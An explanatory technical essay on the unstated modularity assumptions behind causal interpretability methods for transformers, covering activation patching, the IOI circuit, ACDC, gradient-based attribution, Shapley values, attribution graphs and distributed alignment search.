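# Modularity assumptions in causal interpretability methods

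## Interventions on neural networks and the meaning of modularity

Causal interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its output. They do this by changing something inside the network and measuring what happens. For example, a researcher might switch off one small part of a language model, find that the model stops completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and conclude that the part was responsible for that ability. To justify this conclusion, the researcher needs both the measurement and assumptions about how separable the parts of the network are. Papers in the field rarely state these assumptions.

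Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare interventions on neural networks with experiments in which biologists remove a gene or activate chosen neurons with light. They contrast intervention with probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to detect some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. They give the analogy of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word in any meaningful sense. Researchers intervene to find out which internal information affects the output.

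### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers computed for a particular input are *activations*, and a single position in a list is a *neuron*. Each layer computes its numbers using multipliers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with the input.

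Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running list of numbers for each token. This list is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. These components never overwrite the stream. Each one takes the stream as its input and adds its own output to it, so that after n layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the stream is a sum:

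hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the initial encoding of the text, aₖ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and mₖ is the output of that layer's MLP block. Each component has its own term, but each term depends on the terms before it, because a component computes its output from whatever the earlier components have left in the stream. Transformers also rescale the stream before each component uses it, a step known as layer normalisation. For a fixed input this mostly amounts to multiplying everything by one number, but that number depends on the whole stream, so a change to one term can alter the scale of all the others.

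An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when that token receives a large weight. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head moves information from, and values determine what information it moves.

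After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers often track the *logit difference* between a right and a wrong answer, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For instance, a logit difference of 3.56 means the right answer is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

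Heads, neurons and layers are *components*, parts that a method treats as single units. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A component is *polysemantic* if it responds to, or performs, several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and for images of cars. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is the standard study of superposition in small artificial networks, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

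### The IOI circuit

Much of the debate about these methods goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does so partly because the answer is a single token and partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with.

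Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output on the original sentence, along chosen paths, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found. This led them to 26 heads, the *IOI circuit*, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

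Two routes supply the information that "John" occurs twice. In the first, *duplicate-token heads* at the second "John" attend to the first and add its position to the residual stream. In the second, *previous-token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went". *Induction heads* at the second "John" then match this information and attend to "went", and their output also encodes the position of the first "John" and the fact that the name is repeated.

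The remaining groups work at the end of the sentence, at the word "to". *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and use the information earlier heads wrote there to change the queries of the *name-mover heads*, which attend to names in the sentence and copy them to the output. With the S-inhibition heads in place, the name-movers give little attention to either "John" and an average attention weight of 0.59 to "Mary". *Negative name-mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this guards the model against very confident mistakes. *Backup name-mover heads* take over the copying only if someone removes the regular name-movers.

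The evidence for these labels is uneven. To test the name-movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The duplicate-token label rests mainly on where the heads attend, and Wang and colleagues list further checks that they did not have time to make. They also studied only attention and did not intervene on the MLP blocks. They tested the whole circuit by keeping its heads and replacing the output of the other heads with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserved 87% of the original logit difference.

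### Causal models and the idea of modularity

To call the name-movers responsible for the output is to make a causal claim, and there is a standard notation for such claims. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with one equation for each. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the equation for variable number i as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

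PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and Uᵢ for influences that the model does not explain. The sign := marks an assignment, which means that the right-hand side determines the left but not vice versa. An *intervention* replaces one equation. A hard intervention sets the variable to a constant, written do(X = x), while a soft one changes the function or the unexplained term. The other equations stay the same. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of turning on a garden hose, which wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

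An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows how much depends on that last condition. Take the two equations

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting Y = aX + U into Z = bX + cY + V gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Observing X, Y and Z cannot show whether the original equation for Z or the rewritten one is correct, because both imply the same correlations. But according to the original equation, raising Y by one unit raises Z by c, while according to the rewritten one it has no effect on Z. An experiment that changes Y can therefore show which is correct, provided that the intervention does not also alter the process that produces Z.

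*Modularity* is the property that one part of a system can be changed while the other parts keep working as before. The idea first appeared in economics, where it was called autonomy. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation in an economic model leaves the others as they are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the same assumption the basis of his theory of causation. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo as the first to see that economic models could guide policy. This use depends on modularity, because a model can predict the effect of a new tax only if its other equations still hold after the tax is introduced.

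*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) includes modularity in its definition of a mechanism, requiring that one could in principle change the behaviour of one part independently of the others. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) argues that anyone who thinks causes are what people can use to manipulate effects must also accept the causal Markov condition. This condition states that once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing except its own effects carries further information about it. Other philosophers disagree, including Cartwright, who argues in *Modularity* that there can be causation without modularity.

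The term "modularity" is often also used for a stronger idea, the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. As Schölkopf and colleagues define it, the principle requires that changing one mechanism does not change another, which is modularity in the weaker sense, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. They make the second requirement precise by representing each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space compared with compressing them separately. Their example is the relation between altitude and temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different heights, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, and a list of the stations' heights gives no information about that effect.

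There is little reason to expect a trained network to meet the second part. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error, and the IOI circuit contains several heads that do nearly the same thing, so one head's weights probably carry information about another's.

### Modular by construction

The basic definition is a different matter. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's computation as a complete causal graph, in which components stand between the input and the output. On this view the activations are the variables and the weights fix the equations. To measure the importance of a component z on an input x, researchers compare some measure m of the output, such as the logit difference, with and without an intervention:

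indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The value z₁ is the one the component naturally takes on that input, and z₂ comes from elsewhere. If z₂ comes from a run on another sentence, for example, the procedure is called *activation patching*.

Patching overwrites an activation but doesn't change any weights. Later components usually produce different outputs because they receive different inputs, but each still computes the same function, which is enough to satisfy the basic definition of modularity. A network with fixed weights cannot change these functions in the middle of a run. Whether other systems are modular is an empirical question, and some may not be. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of an immune system, which may change its own response to a virus without any outside intervention.

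The dispute is therefore about what researchers may infer about the *roles* of the parts. The weights fix a component's function, which is the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs, but its role is what it contributes to a behaviour, and that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that when causes combine non-linearly, how much effect changing one of them has depends on the values of the others.

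In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model runs two identical circuits side by side and joins their results with an OR, so the answer is right if either circuit works. Switching off either circuit alone does not change the output. Each function in the model stays intact throughout and modularity holds perfectly, but a researcher who tested the circuits one at a time would measure zero effect for each and might report that neither matters.

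### Six further assumptions

To infer a role from a measured effect, researchers rely on one or more of six further assumptions. A network can satisfy some of them and violate others. In the toy case, for instance, each circuit has a single role, but the circuits' effects are not additive.

- *Additive effects* is the assumption that the effect of changing several components is the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the IOI task when they removed any one MLP block after the first, but could not do the task at all when they removed all of those blocks together.

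- *Stable roles* is the assumption that other components contribute as before when one is changed or removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads had taken over.

- *Single function* is the assumption that each unit does one job, so that researchers can read its effect as the effect of that job. Earlier work had described induction heads as continuing a repeated pattern by copying whatever followed it last time, but in the IOI circuit they supply information about position.

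- *Separate encoding* is the assumption that each concept has its own part of the activations and that researchers can change it alone. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, exchanged the feature for the name "Mike" in an arithmetic problem for one linked to the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, though only after they had retrained it around features that overlap less than usual.

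- *Free recombination* is the assumption that parts of activations from different inputs can be combined into a state that the network treats as normal. Wang and colleagues relied on it when they inserted the outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with an altered name position into a run on the original sentence, which produced a mixture that perhaps no real sentence would.

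- *Unique decomposition* is the assumption that intervention results pick out one account of the network's structure. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and on its own it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46.

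## What activation patching and attribution methods assume

If a researcher overwrites the output of one attention head and the logit difference falls by 2, that measurement is correct however much the network's components interact. Interpreting the drop as the head's contribution to the behaviour requires assumptions. Some methods save time by calculating an effect instead of measuring it, so a false assumption can make the calculated effect itself wrong.

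### Noising, denoising and ablation

Activation patching usually needs two prompts that differ in some chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. The later layers recompute as usual, and the researcher records how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". A full study repeats this for every component of interest.

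The prompt on which the model shows the behaviour is the *clean* prompt, and the other is the *corrupted* prompt. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure the result as the indirect effect of a component n with its sign reversed:

I(n) = L(clean | do(n = n(corrupted))) − L(clean)

where L is the output metric. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run, so the two prompts trade places in the formula. *Ablation* also alters the clean run, but with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input.

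Noising tests whether a component's normal value is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two can disagree. In an AND gate, the output is 1 only if parts A and B both carry clean values. Noising either part lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising either part alone leaves it at 0. In an OR gate, like the toy case of two parallel circuits, noising either part alone leaves the output at 1, while denoising either part raises it from 0 to 1. Corrupting both parts lowers the output by 1 in each gate, but the separate noising effects sum to 2 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate.

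Denoising can also miss components that the behaviour depends on. In another of their made-up circuits, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value was computed from the clean words and the head's clean output. A researcher who looked only for components that restore the behaviour would therefore miss the head.

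Interpreting I(n) as n's share of the behaviour requires four of the six assumptions: additive effects, stable roles, single function and free recombination. Without additive effects, the shares of several components do not sum to the whole. Stable roles are needed because later layers recompute, and if one of them compensates, the measured effect is the component's work minus the compensation. Single function is needed to infer what a component does from the size of its effect, since a head that does two things on these prompts still yields only one number. Free recombination is needed because the patched run combines a component's response to the Louvre with a network that is otherwise processing the Colosseum. This assumption fails, for example, if the patch switches on a dormant parallel circuit, a possibility that Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list among the unstated assumptions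 of patching papers.

Activation patching does not require separate encoding, because the researcher replaces the component's whole output. Unique decomposition matters only when someone combines several results to claim a unique circuit.

### The choice of replacement value

Each replacement value compares the component with a different baseline. Zero ablation removes everything the component adds, including any constant it adds on every input. If later layers depend on that constant, losing it may do more damage than losing information. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. But the average of a head's outputs for "Mary", "John" and a hundred other names need not resemble its output for any name, so researchers must assume that later layers treat the average as uninformative.

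A replacement value taken from a corrupted prompt is one the component actually produces. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend using such values, partly because they tend to disturb the network less and partly because they keep fixed whatever the two prompts share. But patching this way finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect that the answer should be a country.

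The meaning of a patching result depends on small details of the corrupted prompt. Take an IOI sentence that begins "John and Mary" and then repeats "John". If the corrupted version repeats "Mary" instead, both the correct name and its position change. If it also reverses the opening to "Mary and John", the correct name changes but its position stays the same. Only the first version can reveal a component that tracks position. Narrow prompt pairs make the single-function assumption easier to satisfy, because a component's other functions are more likely to stay constant, but they also hide those functions.

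Patching in realistic values does not always work better than patching in zeros. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search algorithm on two tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so that they could check its results. The search did poorly with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

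### Paths and automated circuit discovery

Patching a component changes the input of everything that reads from it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A influences B both directly and through C. Changing A gives the *total effect* on B. Changing only the value passed from A to B gives the *direct effect*. This second operation patches an *edge* of the network's graph. Patching a component is the same as patching every edge that leaves it, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out.

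*Path patching* extends this to whole routes from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. They give each copy its own label and feed the counterfactual input x′ only to the routes under test. To test the route through f₀ and then f₁, they compute

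f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the output barely changes, the route is unimportant for that pair of inputs. This formula relies on free recombination, because f₁ receives the sum of one input's f₀ output and another input's x, a sum that might never occur in ordinary use.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. In that account, a previous-token head supplies the keys, while the queries and values come directly from the tokens. When they kept only those routes into the induction heads, they could explain 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same positions helped raise this to 49%.

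Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each step it corrupts one more edge and measures how far the output probabilities have drifted from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If H is the current graph, G the full model and e the edge, the algorithm deletes e permanently when

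KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC measures effects exactly, but it decides which parts to keep one at a time, and interactions between parts make the order matter. In the OR gate, it removes whichever part it tests first, since the other is still enough to produce the output, and then has to keep the second. Reversing the order reverses which part is kept. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. The algorithm also tended to miss the negative name-mover heads, which reduce performance. It recovered them only with very small thresholds, and never when it optimised the logit difference. Calling the surviving graph "the circuit" therefore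 requires assuming unique decomposition, in addition to the four assumptions behind ordinary patching.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers can also read contributions off the residual stream without intervening at all. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, split the sum that makes up the stream more finely, so that each attention head has its own term. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the normalised stream by a fixed vector for that token. If u is the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", and s is the normalisation scale on this input, the *direct logit attribution* of a component that adds c to the stream is

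u · c / s

These contributions sum to the logit difference, apart from a constant. The effects are additive here because the researcher treats s as fixed, although it depends on the whole stream.

Researchers usually go further and interpret u · c / s as what the model would lose without the component. That requires stable roles, because later components also read c and may respond to its absence. Kramár and colleagues note that direct and total effects often differ substantially for this reason, and that a component at any position except the last has no direct effect. The duplicate-token heads of the IOI circuit act at the second "John", so their direct logit attribution is zero, even though the name-movers depend on their output.

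### Gradient estimates

Exact patching takes one run of the model per component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate:

I(n) ≈ (n(corrupted) − n(clean)) · ∂L/∂n

The derivative, or *gradient*, is the rate at which the metric changes with a very small change in n during the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so covering the whole model takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

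The estimate extrapolates linearly from the clean value to the corrupted one, so it fails if the response is flat at the start and steep further on. Consider a head that divides its attention between "Mary" and one other token. Its weight on "Mary" is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is now the difference between the two attention scores. Suppose the metric is 4σ(s), and let s be 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after a researcher patches the head's query.

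- The true effect is 4 × (0.119 − 0.998) = −3.51.
- The gradient at s = 6 is 4 × 0.00247 = 0.0099, and s changes by −8, so the estimate is −0.08.

The estimate is about 45 times too small. Attention is *saturated* at the clean value, meaning that small changes in s hardly affect it, so a head that attends firmly to the right name looks irrelevant. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α grows large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α). The other token's weight is 0.0025 here, so the patch has to cover about 6 of its 8 units before attention changes much.

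Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key changes and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example this gives the exact effect, −3.51, because everything after the attention weights is linear. AtP\* also addresses errors that arise when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.02. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time, which disrupts the near-cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the results.

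In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) correct for curvature directly. They write the error for a change δ as ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H holds the second derivatives of the metric, and add the first term back to the estimate. In the worked example, this improves the estimate only to −0.39, while splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −3.68. On IOI in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they found that a single correction raised the error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects, while five steps lowered it to 18%. On GPT-2, five steps cut the error from 18% to 3%.

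Zhang and Wang argue that fixes like those in AtP\* target the wrong source of error, since most of the error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component. Curvature at the patched component had almost no correlation with curvature across the whole network (r = 0.04). The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Many of the components that attribution patching missed in Kramár and colleagues' tests were queries and keys, which feed straight into the attention weights, whereas Zhang and Wang tested head outputs and neurons and did not compare their method with AtP\*. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2, so it may help to patch a few components exactly and use the results to adjust the estimates for the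 rest.

None of this restores additive effects. If several components change together, the effect up to second order is

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ

where g is the gradient. Attribution patching supplies the first sum, and Zhang and Wang's correction supplies the second. The third contains the *interaction terms*, which show how changing one component alters the effect of changing another. Zhang and Wang leave them out because they do not affect the ranking of components patched one at a time. That is true, but a circuit is a set of components that have to work together.

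*Edge attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and can build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that these estimates fit the true patching effects weakly (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects by about a factor of two on average. Because the method selects edges separately, the selected edges may not connect to one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models above 160 million parameters, circuits from a version that averages gradients over several points kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

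Kramár and colleagues also tried a form of real patching that takes less compute. They corrupted random subsets of components and compared the average effect when a given component was in the subset with the average when it was not. This estimate is unbiased if components do not interact, so it too relies on additive effects.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over the whole journey from clean to corrupted values instead of taking it only at the start:

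IGᵢ = δᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂aᵢ (a + tδ) dt

Here a is the clean activation, δ is the change, and t is the fraction of the change made so far. If only one component changes, the integral equals its patching effect exactly, so saturation is no longer a problem with enough steps. With ten steps, however, estimates for factual recall in Zhang and Wang's smaller models still had errors of 32–64%. Such errors are odd for a method that must converge on the right answer. Either ten steps are too few for those prompts, or something else makes the estimates differ from the reference values.

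If all the components move together, their scores add up to the joint effect. This can look like evidence of additive effects, but the sum comes out right for any smooth function, because the method divides the interactions among the components. *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide them by a different rule. Let v(S) be the metric when the parts in S have clean values and the other parts have corrupted ones. With n parts in all, the share of part i is

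φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

summed over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average gain from restoring part i, taken over all the orders in which one could restore the parts. For the IOI circuit's 26 heads the exact calculation needs about 67 million runs per sentence, so researchers normally sample.

Shapley values give each part ½ in both the OR gate and the AND gate, even though noising and denoising give opposite results for the two gates. The shares also depend on the attribution method. If the metric is x²y and both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives ⅔ to x and ⅓ to y, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Both sets of shares add up to 1, and no experiment could show that one division is correct, because the two inputs produce the joint effect together.

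*Contextual decomposition* uses a third rule. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits each activation into a part that stems from the component being studied and a part that does not, usually starting from the component's deviation from its mean. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so splitting both produces four products. The method credits the component only with the product of its own two parts and counts both mixed products as part of the remainder. If all four parts equal 1, the component gets 1 of the 4 units, whereas Shapley values would give it 2. The method averaged 97% (chance is 50%) on a standard measure of how well it recovered the heads in three circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand, mostly through patching. This is good evidence that it finds the same heads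 as they did, but it does not test the rule for dividing interactions.

Researchers usually read each of these scores as a part's own contribution, which assumes that the parts' effects are additive. The methods also assume that parts can be freely recombined, since Shapley values depend on every mixture of clean and corrupted parts, and integrated gradients depend on blends between two real activations.

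### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks often do too many things to label, so some researchers replace them with learned features. Barez and colleagues describe a version that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025. It uses *cross-layer transcoders*, extra networks that learn to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, in which the edge from a source feature to a later target feature has the weight

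A = z · Σₗ (r · Jₗwₗ)

Here z is the source feature's activation, wₗ is the direction it writes at layer l, and r is the direction the target feature reads. The matrix Jₗ maps what the source writes at layer l to the target's input, through the residual stream and the attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate Jₗ with the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed at their values from this prompt, and they stop gradients from flowing through the MLP outputs in between. Every remaining step is linear, so the contributions to a target's input add up. The assumptions of additive effects and stable roles hold inside the calculation because the researchers have removed the mechanisms that could violate them.

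Holding attention patterns fixed can leave out an important part of a mechanism. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit work by redirecting the name-movers' attention. With attention patterns fixed, an attribution graph can show what the name-movers copied from "Mary" but not why they attended to "Mary". In other settings much less is lost. *Whose Effect Is It?* froze the attention weights and found that patching a whole internal state kept 0.90 of its effect. The fraction kept probably depends on how much of the task is determining where to attend, which is most of the task for IOI.

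A researcher who uses a graph to predict the effect of changing a feature must assume that the model's real attention patterns would not change in response. Labeling the features assumes single function, and treating each one as something that can be changed alone assumes separate encoding. Using these features also assumes unique decomposition, because they come from a trained dictionary that only approximates the MLP blocks and might have turned out differently.

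### Assumptions by method

In the table, "calculation" means that the resulting number or circuit depends on the assumption, and "interpretation" means that only the way the result is usually read depends on it. "Fixed" means that the researchers make the assumption true within the calculation by holding something constant. The gradient methods also need the response to be nearly linear over the patch. This is different from effects being additive, because a response can be linear in each variable separately while the variables still interact, as in the product xy.

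| Method | Additive effects | Stable roles | Single function | Separate encoding | Free recombination | Unique decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, denoising, ablation | interpretation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | – |
| Path patching | interpretation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | – |
| ACDC | interpretation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | interpretation |
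| Direct logit attribution | calculation (fixed) | interpretation | interpretation | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, one component | interpretation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | – |
| Circuits from top-scoring edges | calculation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | interpretation |
| Patching random subsets | calculation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | – |
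| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | interpretation | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation | – |
| Attribution graphs | calculation (fixed) | calculation (fixed) | interpretation | interpretation | – | interpretation |

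## What causal abstraction and distributed alignment search assume

Activation patching measures the size of an effect but doesn't show what the patched activation represents. Researchers who use *causal abstraction* start with a hypothesis about this, written as a simple algorithm that solves the task. They match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network and check whether making the same change in both gives the same answer. The algorithm can combine its variables in any way, so this approach doesn't need additive effects, but it relies much more on separate encoding and free recombination.

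### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs a system on the base but sets one internal variable to the value it takes on the source. On a neural network, this is activation patching. Causal abstraction also applies the intervention to an algorithm, whose rules determine the resulting output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. The algorithm copies its two inputs into variables V₁ and V₂ and answers "true" if both are true. The network receives x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false) and computes two neurons:

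H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher matches V₁ to H₁, with (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. In the algorithm, giving V₁ its source value changes the output from false to true. In the network, H₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and H₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. They sum to 1.54, so the network's output is still false and doesn't match the algorithm's.

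Rotating the pair (H₁, H₂) by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, Y₁ = x₁ and Y₂ = x₂. If the researcher swaps Y₁ instead and then rotates back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does. The same swap works for every pair of inputs. V₁ is encoded along a direction that combines both neurons rather than in either neuron alone.

### Constructive and distributed abstraction

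In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two sets. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, also allow a leftover set of neurons that the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a function translates the activity of its neurons into a value of that variable. Together these functions form τ, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input x and every permitted intervention i,

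τ(network's state on x after i) = algorithm's state on τ(x) after τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating must lead to the same state as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Researchers usually define τ only for activations that some input produces. Setting a neuron to an arbitrary number is then not a permitted intervention, because it has no counterpart in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this weaker version of causal abstraction *input-restricted* and note that researchers typically use it.

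The AND network shows why requiring non-overlapping sets of neurons can be too strict. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping neurons directly assumes that a variable sits in a particular set of them. In a *distributed abstraction*, the researcher first applies an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to each layer's activations, then assigns variables to non-overlapping sets of the transformed coordinates. In the AND network, the alignment map is the rotation, and the sets are {Y₁} and {Y₂}. This lets one neuron help encode several variables, though each coordinate can still encode at most one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a more general treatment that also defines the swaps on disjoint sets of transformed variables.

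Choosing an alignment map means assuming something about how the network encodes information. Leaving the activations unchanged assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while a rotation assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations. A flexible nonlinear map assumes much less, but Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

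Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define modularity for such coordinates by two rules. Setting two different coordinates must give the same result in either order, and setting one coordinate twice must give the same result as the second setting alone. The digits of a whole number satisfy both rules. Changing the tens digit of 374 to 9 and the units digit to 1 gives 391 in either order, although a single number stores all three digits.

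Any rotation of a layer, even a random one, also satisfies these rules, so modularity in this sense holds automatically, as it does for a network with fixed weights. Testing whether a coordinate acts as a variable in the algorithm requires checking the network's outputs after a swap.

### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to learn it:

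1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network (such as one layer at one token), and a number of coordinates k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R. This is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, and rotate back.
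4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the matching interchange intervention.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

If h is the original activation and P is the projection onto the k chosen directions, steps 2 and 3 amount to

h\* = h(base) + P · [h(source) − h(base)]

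Swapping k directions is the same as ordinary activation patching when k equals the full size of the activation. The method needs only the k directions it swaps, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns only those when it applies DAS to a Llama model.

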